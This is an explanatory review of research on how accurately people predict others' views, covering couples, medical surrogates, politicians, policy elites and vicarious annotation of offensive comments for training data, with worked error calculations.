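Setting aside one's own view improves a prediction only if better evidence replaces it. In one of the earlier couples experiments, imagining their partner's view lowered the correlation between people's predictions and their own opinions from 0.57 to 0.37. But the correlation between their predictions and their partner's actual opinions hardly changed, at 0.48 without imagining and 0.46 with it.

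The replacement may be a stereotype. In another experiment, students had a short conversation with a stranger and then predicted how much the stranger would like films aimed mainly at women, such as *Pretty Woman*, or mainly at men, such as *Transformers*. Some received instructions to think carefully about the stranger's personality, background and tastes. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for the control group. After such a short conversation, they may have had little to base their predictions on except the stranger's sex and their own beliefs about what men and women like.

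The experiments do not show that stereotypes caused the loss of accuracy. Eyal and colleagues tested other explanations, such as thinking too hard or distrusting one's intuition, and found none that fit. They also note that in some other studies, perspective taking made people rely less on stereotypes. That could reduce accuracy too, because some stereotypes, including several about age, are fairly accurate. Setting aside a stereotype or one's own view improves predictions only if people replace it with better evidence.

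### Long acquaintance

In the study by Scheibehenne and colleagues, older couples predicted each other's preferences less accurately than younger couples who had been together for only about two years, even though decades of living together should have given them much better evidence. The older couples did worse on both kitchen designs and food, which couples deal with every day. Across all ages, partners were correct for 46% of dishes and 33% of kitchen designs.

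The older participants thought 62% of their predictions were right, but only 36.5% were. They would have got 44% right by always giving the most common answer in their partner's age group. They also knew their own generation better than the younger participants knew theirs. When they predicted the ratings of an average person of their partner's age and sex, they named the most common answer for 44% of the items, compared with 33% for the younger participants.

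These scores look less poor given that participants who rated the same items again six to eight weeks later repeated their own answer only 53% of the time. The researchers also chose somewhat uncommon dishes and films so that partners could not just remember what the other had said. Because the study compared different couples instead of following the same ones for 40 years, the gap may come from age or generation. The study is good evidence that knowing someone for a long time does not guarantee accuracy, but weaker evidence that it reduces accuracy.

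### From individuals to groups

Most of these experiments asked for predictions about one person, while a developer often wants to know a group's average or the share of the group that would prefer a given reply. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. If imagining Brazilians' views makes a rater guess too high for some and too low for others, her estimate for Brazil as a whole might be no less accurate. But if it makes her think of all Brazilians as devout, her errors will go in the same direction and won't cancel. The results of Eyal and colleagues therefore don't show whether imagining other people's views improves estimates about groups.

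Anchoring does apply to predictions about groups, because participants in the cola and email experiments estimated what percentage of other people would respond in a certain way. Imagining a group's view probably fails for the same basic reason as imagining one person's view, which is that it gives the rater no new information.

Imagining another group's view could still help someone who would otherwise not think about that group. These experiments don't test that case, because even the control participants were asked to predict another person. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective taking might prompt a politician to consider what she already knows about citizens before she proposes a policy, even if it does not make that knowledge more accurate. An instruction to think about Brazilian users might likewise help a rater who would otherwise report her own taste, provided that she knows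 something about them.

### Asking, base rates and feedback

Asking people for their views works better than imagining them, but most people do not ask thoroughly. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (Damen, Pollmann and Grassow, 2021) reports three studies in which participants could question the person whose views they were predicting. In the first, participants predicted how happy someone would be with various divisions of money, with a chat window open beside the questionnaire. Only 26% asked the person about this, and asking did not improve their predictions. In the other two studies, which covered opinions on prices and attitudes to a range of topics, most participants asked something and asking improved predictions, but only 23% and 12.5%, respectively, asked thoroughly. Confidence discouraged people from asking, and telling them that asking was the best strategy did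 not make them ask more.

Base rates, meaning the actual frequencies of answers in a population, can also help. The older couples could have been almost eight percentage points more accurate by giving their age group's most common answer every time. But that strategy requires data from the group and hides any disagreement within it. Seeing the true percentages made the students in Krueger and Clement's study somewhat more accurate, but they kept projecting.

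The type of feedback people receive may affect whether their later predictions improve. In an experiment with 142 students, Damen and colleagues either told students whether their judgment about a voicemail was correct or showed them how the recipient had interpreted the message. Both kinds of feedback led students to correct that judgment to about the same degree, but only seeing the recipient's interpretation reduced their bias on later messages. Developers training raters might therefore get better results by showing them what members of the target group said than by only marking their guesses right or wrong.

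### Averaging many guesses

Averaging worked well for the supermarket items in the previous section because buyers and non-buyers erred in opposite directions. It didn't remove the error in the cola experiment, where all 30 students knew which drink was which and so erred in the same direction. Their average guess of 64.8% was about 15 points too high.

If the guessers share a bias b, their individual guesses scatter around the average by s, and their remaining errors are independent, then the typical error of an average of n guesses is

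√(b² + s²/n)

The reported statistics imply that guesses in the group with no prize varied by about 18 points. One guess would typically be off by √(15² + 18²) ≈ 23 points, and an average of 30 guesses by about 15. Averaging more guesses would hardly reduce the error further.

Direct testing does not have this limit. If half of all students can identify the drinks, a random sample of 12 uninformed students estimates this share with a typical error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 14 percentage points. With 100 students, the typical error falls to 5 points. Testing a dozen people would therefore be slightly more accurate than averaging any number of guesses with that bias. The bias can shrink, however, as it did when students could win a prize.

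### Asking people about their own circle

Researchers can also ask people about others they know. With a social-circle question, election researchers ask respondents what percentage of their friends, relatives, colleagues and other acquaintances will vote for each party, then average the answers over a representative sample. Mirta Galesic and colleagues found in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018) that this method predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than asking people how they themselves would vote.

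The method also worked in elections with many parties. For *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (2022), Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues asked 2,230 people in the Netherlands and 1,963 in Sweden how they would vote and how their social circles would vote. In the Netherlands, predictions from the social-circle question were off by an average of 1.26 percentage points per party, compared with 1.45 for the question about respondents' own intentions. In Sweden, the errors were 1.41 and 2.20 points. By January 2025, the researchers had found the social-circle question more accurate in eight elections, according to *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), a report by the Complexity Science Hub (CSH), where Galesic works. In Austria in 2024, the average error was 1.9 points for the social-circle question and 3 for the own-intention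 question.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues list possible reasons why asking people how their acquaintances will vote can improve election predictions. Respondents provide information about people the poll did not reach, and they may be more willing to report a friend's support for a controversial party than their own. Their acquaintances may also influence how they eventually vote. Most people's circles lean toward their own views, but these leanings can largely balance out in a representative sample.

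The social-circle question sometimes fails badly. It predicted 14% of the vote for the Dutch Labor Party, which won 5.7%. Asking people how they themselves intended to vote gave a closer estimate of 10.2%. Labor's support had collapsed since the previous election, so respondents may have been reporting how their acquaintances used to vote. In 2020, as Galesic acknowledged, answers to the social-circle question wrongly suggested that Donald Trump might narrowly win the US Electoral College, though the poll had too few respondents in each state for good state forecasts.

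Respondents can also estimate how the whole electorate will vote. CSH reports that these estimates did slightly better than the social-circle question in the 2024 US and Austrian elections, but not in earlier US elections. *Social Networks and Citizen Election Forecasting* found that the size and political composition of people's social networks, and how often they discussed politics, helped predict how accurate their forecasts were, while the networks' diversity and expertise did not.

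In all of these polls, the respondents belonged to the electorate whose votes they were predicting. A representative sample of Americans asked about their social circles would mostly describe other Americans, so their answers would be of little use for predicting what Brazilians prefer. A rater with many Brazilian friends could report what they have told her, but her friends might not be typical of Brazilians, and averaging reports from more raters like her would not correct for that.

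## How well do relatives, officials and political opponents know what others want?

Researchers often find large errors when they compare predictions made as part of a job or a family duty with what patients, voters and poor people say for themselves. The people making these predictions usually have more information than a rater guessing about strangers. A woman choosing treatment for her unconscious husband, for example, may have known him for decades. A state legislator talks to constituents and can lose an election by misjudging them.

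### Relatives choosing for patients

When a patient is too ill to communicate, doctors turn to a surrogate, who may be someone the patient named in advance or the next of kin. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should predict what the patient would have chosen and choose that, even if the surrogate would prefer something else.

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients whether a surrogate predicted their wishes correctly, so they use hypothetical illnesses. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, people who can still answer say whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in a given situation, and their surrogates separately predict their answers. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*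 (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and always predicting the most common answer could do better. The figure also doesn't show whether surrogates mostly err toward too much treatment or too little.

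Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. In the experiment by Eyal and colleagues, asking a partner improved predictions, but only for the exact statements the couples had discussed. A wife whose husband has told her he never wants to be a burden may still not know whether he would accept a ventilator for two weeks.

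More than 90% of the scenarios in the review involved treatment needed to save or prolong life, so the 68% may not apply to ordinary medical decisions. The patients' answers are also an imperfect standard, because a healthy person imagining a coma may choose differently from someone who is ill.

Many of the errors come from projection. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) studied 60 college students who predicted a parent's wishes and 361 elderly outpatients with the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the wishes of the person they were predicting for. As with other predictions, projecting less would not necessarily make surrogates more accurate.

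Surrogates may also choose something other than what they predict. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would decide. Participants expected their partner to decide much as they would themselves. But they were more likely to accept a life-saving treatment that could reduce quality of life when choosing for their partner than for themselves, perhaps because people find it harder to refuse treatment for someone they love.

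### Predicting a patient from other patients

A patient preference predictor is a statistical model that estimates what a patient would choose, based on what similar people say they would want. It could use the patient's age, sex, religion and education, along with medical facts such as the chance of recovery. The simplest version ignores the patient's characteristics and predicts the most common choice in each situation. In 2000, the physician William Smucker and colleagues reported that this method predicted elderly patients' choices about as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did.

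Shalowitz and colleagues tried another simple rule in 2007. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and that they refuse it otherwise. This rule was also about as accurate as surrogates. A model that used more information about each patient might do better, but its developers would first need to survey many people about their treatment wishes.

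Two predictors with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would want it. A model that always predicts refusal is right about the 70 but wrong about all 30 who want treatment. Relatives might be right about 49 of the 70 and 19 of the 30, or 68 in total. They would be slightly less accurate than the model, but 19 people who wanted treatment would get it. Adding age or religion to the model would help only as far as they distinguish people who want treatment from those who don't.

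In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on a patient's own writings and records. In principle, such a model could detect that a patient's wishes are unusual. That digital twins have been weak at predicting individuals is a reason to test the model against patients' own answers before relying on it. Even if its predictions were accurate, they might not be an acceptable substitute for a patient's consent.

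### Politicians and their constituents

Politicians have to predict what a whole population wants. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) surveyed American politicians in 2012 and 2014. In 2014, about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, including 685 who already held office, estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies. The researchers compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used essentially the same wording.

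The table shows actual support in the average district and the politicians' average estimate. A minus sign means politicians underestimated support. The last two policies are conservative and the others are liberal.

| Policy | Actual support | Average estimate | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
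| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Abortion always allowed | 55% | 46% | −6 | −15 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −6 | −13 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |

On average, politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were on all seven policies. Some of this error could come from guessing near 50% when unsure, which may be why their estimate for background checks was so low. But that can't explain why they put support for an assault-rifle ban at 39% when it was 57%, or why their estimate for legal status was further from 50% than the true figure.

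Projection explains only part of the error. The average of the two parties' errors roughly measures the error they share, and half the difference between them measures how far each party departs from it. For background checks, the shared error is about 37 points and each party departs from it by only 5. For same-sex marriage, the figures are 8 and 6. Birth control was the only issue on which the parties erred in opposite directions, each toward its own position, as projection alone would predict.

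In a few districts, both the Democratic and the Republican candidate took part, and the Republicans again tended to think the district was more conservative than the Democrats did. Two different estimates for the same district can't both be right, so a faulty opinion survey can't explain the whole pattern. Politicians who had conducted more polls weren't significantly more accurate, although most had conducted none. Incumbents were slightly more accurate.

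Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians hear from an unrepresentative sample of constituents. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives. The difference was 41% in districts with a Republican member and about 9% in districts with a Democratic one. This pattern would lead politicians in both parties to hear too much from conservatives, especially Republican politicians. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, which may help explain why the errors about guns were so large.

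### Politicians in other countries

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, found a similar error in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. They interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in person and compared their estimates of public opinion with surveys of citizens. On average across the policies, 81% of the politicians overestimated how conservative the public was. The share ranged from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada.

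Immigration was an exception. Politicians in Belgium and Switzerland thought the public was more conservative on immigration than it was, but those in Canada and Germany thought it was more liberal. In the United States, right-wing politicians had overestimated the public's conservatism more than left-wing ones, but this was not consistently true in these four countries. Except on pensions, conservative citizens were generally no more likely than liberal ones to contact politicians, so unequal contact doesn't seem to explain the overestimate here. Pilet and colleagues suggest that conservatives might express themselves more memorably, or that politicians hear too much from businesses and wealthy citizens.

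In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues analyzed more than 10,000 estimates from the same interviews and found that politicians did better than random guessing but hardly better than ordinary citizens. Politicians regularly got even the majority position wrong. They were about as inaccurate about their own party's voters as about the general public, though they projected their own views more onto their party's voters.

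Part of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. For an experiment in *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) had 788 municipal politicians in Canada place their average constituent on a left–right scale from 0 to 10 and also spread 20 tokens along the scale, each representing 5% of residents. The researchers estimated the true averages from about 94,000 survey responses and census data. The politicians placed the average constituent 0.67 points too far to the right, but the average of their tokens was only 0.19 points too far to the right.

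About two-thirds of this improvement also appeared when politicians gave the single number after placing the tokens, so the task probably made them think harder. In the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, extra effort did not improve accuracy. It may help politicians because they already know something about many kinds of constituents, and placing 20 tokens makes them use more of that knowledge.

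The order of the tokens also helps explain why right-wing politicians made the largest errors. Politicians tended to begin with residents whose views were close to their own and then add too many conservatives. These two errors added up for right-wing politicians but roughly canceled out for left-wing politicians, whose estimates of the average can therefore be fairly accurate.

### Unelected officials and experts

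Lobbyists, civil servants, judges and journalists don't have constituents, but their ideas about what the public will accept can influence policy. For *The people think what I think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) surveyed people in such positions in the United States. Respondents gave their own views on ten policies and estimated public support for each, and the researchers compared these estimates with a survey of likely voters.

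In *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), a Niskanen Center podcast, Furnas said that people who strongly favored a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 percentage points, while those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about the same amount. People with weaker opinions made smaller errors in the same directions. Two officials with strongly opposed views might therefore give estimates about 24 points apart. A gap that large could be reasonable for people whose own opinion was their only evidence, but many of these respondents could look up a poll.

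The pattern was similar across professions and parties and was no stronger among committed partisans. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, repeated the analysis using a separate national survey to measure public opinion. They put the average error at about ten points and found that the results largely held.

Unlike the politicians, these respondents did not generally overestimate the public's conservatism. Republicans slightly overestimated it and Democrats slightly underestimated it. Furnas suggested that unelected officials hear less from the active, conservative-leaning citizens who call their representatives and attend meetings. The choice of policies may also matter, since most of the ten were associated with the Democratic Party. Republicans and Democrats both overestimated support for a carbon tax and underestimated support for a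 wealth tax.

Foreign policy elites thought the American public was more isolationist than it was, according to *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026). The study compared estimates of public opinion from 4,852 elites, including officials, academics and journalists, with the answers of 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. On average, 80% of the elites underestimated support for policies that involved the United States more in the world, and 93% overestimated support for policies that involved it less.

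Even elites who favored an internationalist policy tended to underestimate how many Americans agreed with them. When people wrongly believe that most others disagree with them, the error is called pluralistic ignorance. In one experiment, the elites also made larger errors about public opinion than the public did, despite their knowledge of foreign policy.

### Aid staff and poor people

For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank asked its staff to predict how poor people in cities such as Nairobi, Jakarta and Lima would respond to statements about their lives. Researchers then put the statements to residents of those cities. The staff expected many more poor people to feel helpless and lack control over their future than actually did.

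One statement claimed that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization. Forty-two percent of the staff predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree, but only 11% of the poor people surveyed there did. The 31-point difference is not the average error in the staff's predictions, because 42% is the share of staff who expected a majority to agree.

An aid agency that makes this kind of mistake might pay for a campaign to persuade parents that vaccines are safe when the real problem is that the clinic is far away or closes early. The report recommended that development professionals try out their own programs, for instance by going through the steps to sign up. That could reveal obstacles they hadn't imagined. But well-paid staff wouldn't lose a day's wages by spending a morning in a queue, so they would still need to ask the people who use the program.

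### Political opponents and fellow citizens

People also exaggerate differences between political parties. For *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to various groups. On average, respondents thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when about 6% were. They thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did.

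People misjudged the makeup of both parties, but their errors were larger for the party they opposed. Ahler and Sood's experiments indicated that neither a tendency to overestimate small percentages nor ignorance of how common a group is nationally fully explained the errors. The questions were about who belongs to a party, not what its supporters want, but people may guess what supporters want from who they think belongs. When partisans learned the other party's actual makeup, they saw its supporters as less extreme.

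In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt studied how well people predict the moral values of liberals and conservatives. They gave 2,212 Americans, more than half of them liberals, a questionnaire about how much they cared about values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. Some participants answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. This let the researchers compare the predictions with liberals' and conservatives' own answers.

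Liberals cared more than conservatives about compassion and fairness, and conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Participants correctly predicted the direction of these differences but exaggerated their size. They exaggerated how extreme both their own side and the other side were, so hostility toward opponents can't be the only cause. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups. The participants were volunteers, but this matters less for comparing predicted and actual differences than it would for estimating what all Americans value.

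People can also overestimate how much they differ from their fellow citizens. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents estimated that only 43% of others in their country would do so. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness in every country.

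Saying yes in a survey costs nothing, so the 69% may overstate how many people would pay. Respondents who guessed 43% may partly have been predicting what others would do instead of what they would say. They were still wrong about the survey answers, which are what a developer would usually collect. The error resembles the tendency to think that others are more prejudiced than oneself.

### When people assume too much similarity or too much difference

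In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project their own views onto groups they consider similar to themselves and rely on stereotypes for groups they consider different. Several of these results fit his proposal. Relatives project onto patients, and politicians project more onto their own party's voters than onto the general public. Foreign policy experts often regard the public as unlike themselves, and they seem to rely on an old stereotype of Americans as isolationist. World Bank staff may have relied on a stereotype of poor people in a similar way.

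Other results fit less well. The officials in Furnas and LaPira's study projected their own views onto a public that differs from them in education and political knowledge, while people in the climate survey underestimated support among their compatriots. It probably also matters whether people already have a stereotype about the issue. Many Americans have heard that the public is tired of foreign wars, but fewer have probably heard a standard account of what it thinks about a wealth tax.

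People can also project their own views onto others and still underestimate how many agree with them. Suppose 70% of the public supports a treaty, experts who support it estimate 50%, and experts who oppose it estimate 40%. The supporters' higher estimate is a false consensus effect, but it is still 20 points too low. Kertzer and colleagues found this pattern on many questions. To learn whether proxies overestimate agreement, researchers therefore have to compare the proxies' estimates with the public's own judgments, not only with one another.

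### Ranking groups and measuring the gap

Many of these inaccurate predictions still contain useful information. In the study by Broockman and Skovron, politicians gave higher estimates in districts where support was higher, and the relationship was strong for both parties. Their errors were mostly like those of the shifted proxy in the first section, which was always off by a constant amount. But in districts evenly divided over same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician thought that people opposed it by nearly three to one. A party could use such estimates to find where a policy was most popular, but not to tell whether a majority there supported it.

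In several studies of American and other elites, the correlation between actual and estimated support across domestic issues ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. The elites could tell fairly well which policies were more popular, though they often misjudged how popular they were. On the 24 foreign policy questions, the correlation was only 0.06, so a developer can't assume that a proxy's ranking is reliable without checking it.

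People can also overestimate or underestimate the size of a difference. Participants in Graham and colleagues' study exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives, but foreign policy elites underestimated how much a NATO endorsement would change public opinion. In an experiment about an imaginary military intervention, Americans were 19 points more likely to support it if NATO supported it than if NATO opposed it. The elites correctly predicted that the endorsement would raise support, but they expected a difference of only 4 points.

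The wording of the question may explain some exaggerated gaps. A person asked about a "typical" conservative may describe someone with the views that most distinguish conservatives from others, rather than someone with average views. Dias and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Americans placed the average Democrat and the average Republican far apart on a policy scale. When the same people drew the full range of views in each party, the gap was much smaller and close to the actual gap. A developer who wants to know what Brazilians think of a faith-based reply could ask raters to imagine 20 Brazilians and say how many would choose each rating, instead of asking what a typical Brazilian would prefer.

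## Can raters label on behalf of a group they do not belong to?

The politicians and officials in these studies estimated public opinion on a handful of policies. A company that moderates comments or trains a chatbot may need the views of several groups on thousands of items. It can pay raters to guess those views, a practice called vicarious annotation. Raters can predict another group's labels better than chance, but in the first study designed to test this, their predictions were hardly more accurate than if they had just given their own opinions.

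### How vicarious annotation works

Raters read a comment, say how offensive they find it, and then predict how offensive members of another group would find it. Raters who belong to that group give their own views, which serve as the direct judgments. For each comment, researchers compare the majority prediction with the group's own majority rating. They usually report the agreement across comments as Cohen's kappa.

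For example, one comment on a CNN video argued that Donald Trump and everyone associated with the Capitol insurrection should be in prison. Republican raters found it offensive and wrongly predicted that Independents would too.

Asking raters for both their own opinion and their prediction of another group's opinion also shows whether the prediction is useful. If Democrats' own opinions match Republican opinion as often as their predictions do, the developer gains nothing by asking for the predictions.

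### Agreement without accuracy

The comment about Trump comes from VOICED, a dataset of 2,310 YouTube comments on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC videos (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*). Of these, 1,110 are general, 600 mention guns and 600 mention abortion. The researchers deliberately included comments on which nine automated classifiers disagreed, so the set is harder than a random sample.

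The researchers recruited 753 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In a pilot, 66% of raters were Democrats and only 11% were Independents, so the main study reserved at least six of the 20 places per comment for each group: Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Each rater gave their own view and predicted the views of the other two groups.

The table shows the kappas for the general comments. If two groups each called half of the comments offensive, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that they agreed on 70% of comments, compared with 50% by chance.

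| Group predicted | Raters predicting | Match between raters' own views and the group's | Match between raters' predictions and the group's views | Match between the two sets of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
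| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

On average, the raters' predictions and their own views both matched the other group at about 0.39. Independents would have been slightly more accurate about Republicans if they had reported their own opinions instead.

Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more about what offends Republicans than about anything else in the table, but they were often wrong. The agreement between their predictions was 0.49, while their agreement with Republicans' own views was only 0.37 and 0.35. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a company whose moderators were all Democrats and Independents would get fairly consistent labels for Republican opinion, but those labels might not reflect what Republicans think.

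Agreement among proxy raters does not show that their labels are accurate. Raters can agree because they all know the right answer or because they share the same stereotype, and the labels look the same either way. A developer can measure how much proxies differ from one another without asking the target group, but has to ask the group to find out whether the proxies share an error.

Conversely, proxies who disagree with each other can still be useful. Republicans' and Democrats' predictions about Independents matched each other at only 0.37, the lowest figure in the last column, but the Democrats' predictions matched the Independents' own views at 0.43, the second-highest accuracy in the table.

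The comments about abortion are a more extreme case. Republicans' and Independents' predictions of what offends Democrats matched each other at 0.57, the highest agreement between any two groups in the study, but they matched Democrats' own views no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). High agreement between the predicting groups therefore did not indicate that their predictions were accurate. Democrats' own views on these comments also barely matched the other groups' own views. Democrats may really have reacted differently, or their labels may have been too erratic for anyone to predict.

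On the comments about guns, the kappas between human groups were all close to zero, even when the groups gave their own views. It seems unlikely that Americans share no sense of which comments about guns are offensive. The kappas could be low because raters labeled carelessly or because nearly all the comments received the same label.

The direct judgments are also noisy, which makes the predictions look worse than they are. In the later analysis by Pandita and colleagues, the agreement among individual Republicans was only 0.139 on Krippendorff's alpha, the lowest of the three groups. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average ratings of two separate panels of six Republicans would correlate:

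(6 × 0.139) / (1 + 5 × 0.139) ≈ 0.49

Even a second panel of Republicans would therefore have matched the first only moderately. The comparison is rough, because the formula applies to averages and the kappas to majority verdicts, but it suggests that a kappa of 0.37 is less bad than it sounds. It doesn't explain the result for the abortion comments, where the predictions matched nothing.

### Why Independents predicted best

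Pandita and colleagues reanalyzed the whole dataset (2,338 comments by their count) and compared the groups' majority verdicts using Krippendorff's alpha. Independents predicted both parties best. They scored 0.354 when predicting Republicans, while Democrats scored 0.247. When predicting Democrats, Independents scored 0.353 and Republicans scored 0.330.

Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting others, while a reanalysis by Pandita and colleagues found that Democrats were. The choice of comments may explain the difference, because the earlier conclusion rests on the general comments, while the reanalysis includes those about abortion, where Democrats' predictions were no better than chance. This gives developers reason to be wary of any general ranking of which group predicts others best.

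Pandita and colleagues were not surprised that Independents had more in common with both parties, because Independents split their votes between them in most elections. They also suggested that each party has some members with extreme views, who take offense at comments moderates would tolerate, and that Independents include fewer such people. They did not test this explanation.

Independents may predict both parties fairly well just by projecting their own views, without any special insight into other people. On the general comments, their views were closer to each party's views than the two parties' views were to each other. If projection explains their accuracy, Independents would be good proxies only on issues where their own opinions lie between those of the parties.

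The reanalysis also found that raters from the same group can agree with one another without being accurate. Individual Democrats agreed with one another about what offends Republicans at 0.172, which is more than Republicans agreed among themselves. But the Democrats' predictions matched individual Republicans' answers at only 0.127.

This is a problem for quality control, because companies often remove raters who disagree with the rest. Pandita and colleagues removed the 25 raters with the lowest scores on CrowdTruth, which gives higher scores to raters who agree with others. Nearly all the measures of agreement rose, as they had expected given how CrowdTruth works. But if most raters share a mistaken idea of Republicans, such a filter may remove the few whose idea is accurate.

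Pandita and colleagues considered whether a developer with a limited budget should recruit slightly more Independents than members of either party. They warned against doing so where comments may contain dog whistles, coded insults that most people miss but the targeted group recognizes. They also recommended always including some Democrats, because the other groups did not represent Democrats' views well.

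### Asking for a percentage instead of a verdict

Raters in the VOICED study predicted how offensive another group would find a comment, as if the group had one opinion. Suppose 60% of Republicans would find a comment offensive. Ten raters who know this would all answer yes if asked whether Republicans would be offended, and they would do the same if the true figure were 95%. A developer who counts the answers cannot distinguish the two cases, and might conclude in both that every Republican objects.

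A yes-or-no question can also exaggerate small differences. If one rater thinks 48% of Republicans would object and another thinks 52% would, the first answers no and the second answers yes. Kappa counts this as a complete disagreement, even though their estimates are nearly the same.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, asked raters what percentage of women or men would call a comment toxic. They chose 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers at low, medium and high predicted toxicity. To establish the true percentages, they asked 274 women and 272 men for their own views, which gave about 55 answers from each gender for every comment. Another 258 people then estimated the percentages.

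Women and men sometimes differed noticeably. For instance, 53% of the women and 36% of the men thought a comment comparing circumcision with cutting girls' genitals was toxic. An estimate of 50% for both groups would be 3 points too low for the women and 14 points too high for the men. A single yes-or-no answer could not show the size of these errors.

The estimates varied less from person to person than direct answers do, but were much more biased. Raters tended to underestimate how many people would object to toxic comments and overestimate how many would object to harmless ones. Like the politicians, some may have guessed near 50% when unsure. Errors at the ends of the scale can also go in only one direction, because if nobody finds a comment toxic, every wrong estimate is too high.

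Raters were less biased when they estimated the views of their own gender. Amin and colleagues reused this data and found that raters made larger errors when predicting the other gender, especially when women predicted men. They also found that people's estimates were too low on average, so the underestimates for toxic comments must have outweighed the overestimates for harmless ones.

Raters who estimated the percentages for women and men side by side were less biased than raters who estimated only one. Giving both numbers may have made raters think about how the groups differ, though the experiment did not test why they were less biased.

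### When guessing saves money

A guess about a percentage can be more informative than one person's own answer, even if the guess is biased. A single yes or no from a group member is either 0% or 100%, so it is usually far from the group's true percentage. If a share p of the group would say yes, the typical error of an estimate based on n members' answers is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose that 60% of Brazilians would prefer the faith-based reply, and that an answer from a Brazilian costs ten times as much as a guess from an American. Suppose also that the Americans' guesses share a bias of 20 percentage points and scatter around their average by 20 points. The table applies the formula above to the Brazilians' answers and the formula for averaging biased guesses, from the section on perspective taking, to the Americans' guesses.

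| Budget, in units of one American guess | Brazilians asked | Typical error | American guesses bought instead | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 49 points | 10 | 21 points |
| 20 | 2 | 35 points | 20 | 20 points |
| 60 | 6 | 20 points | 60 | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 | 15 points | 100 | 20 points |

Americans' guesses are clearly better when the developer can afford to hire only one or two Brazilian raters. With six Brazilians, the two methods are about equally accurate. With more than six, the Brazilians are better, because adding more American guesses cannot remove the bias those guesses share.

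The advantage is also greatest when the group's opinion is split, which a developer may not know in advance. If 95% of Brazilians preferred the faith-based reply, one Brazilian's answer would have a typical error of 22 points, and the average of two answers 15. Guesses with the same bias would then save little or nothing.

Duan and colleagues found that when target-group members and outsiders cost the same to ask, asking the target group directly gave more accurate estimates than asking outsiders to guess, at every budget they tried. When a target-group member cost ten times as much as an outsider, outsiders' guesses were more accurate at budgets that covered at most one answer from the target group. As the budget grew, asking the target group eventually became more accurate.

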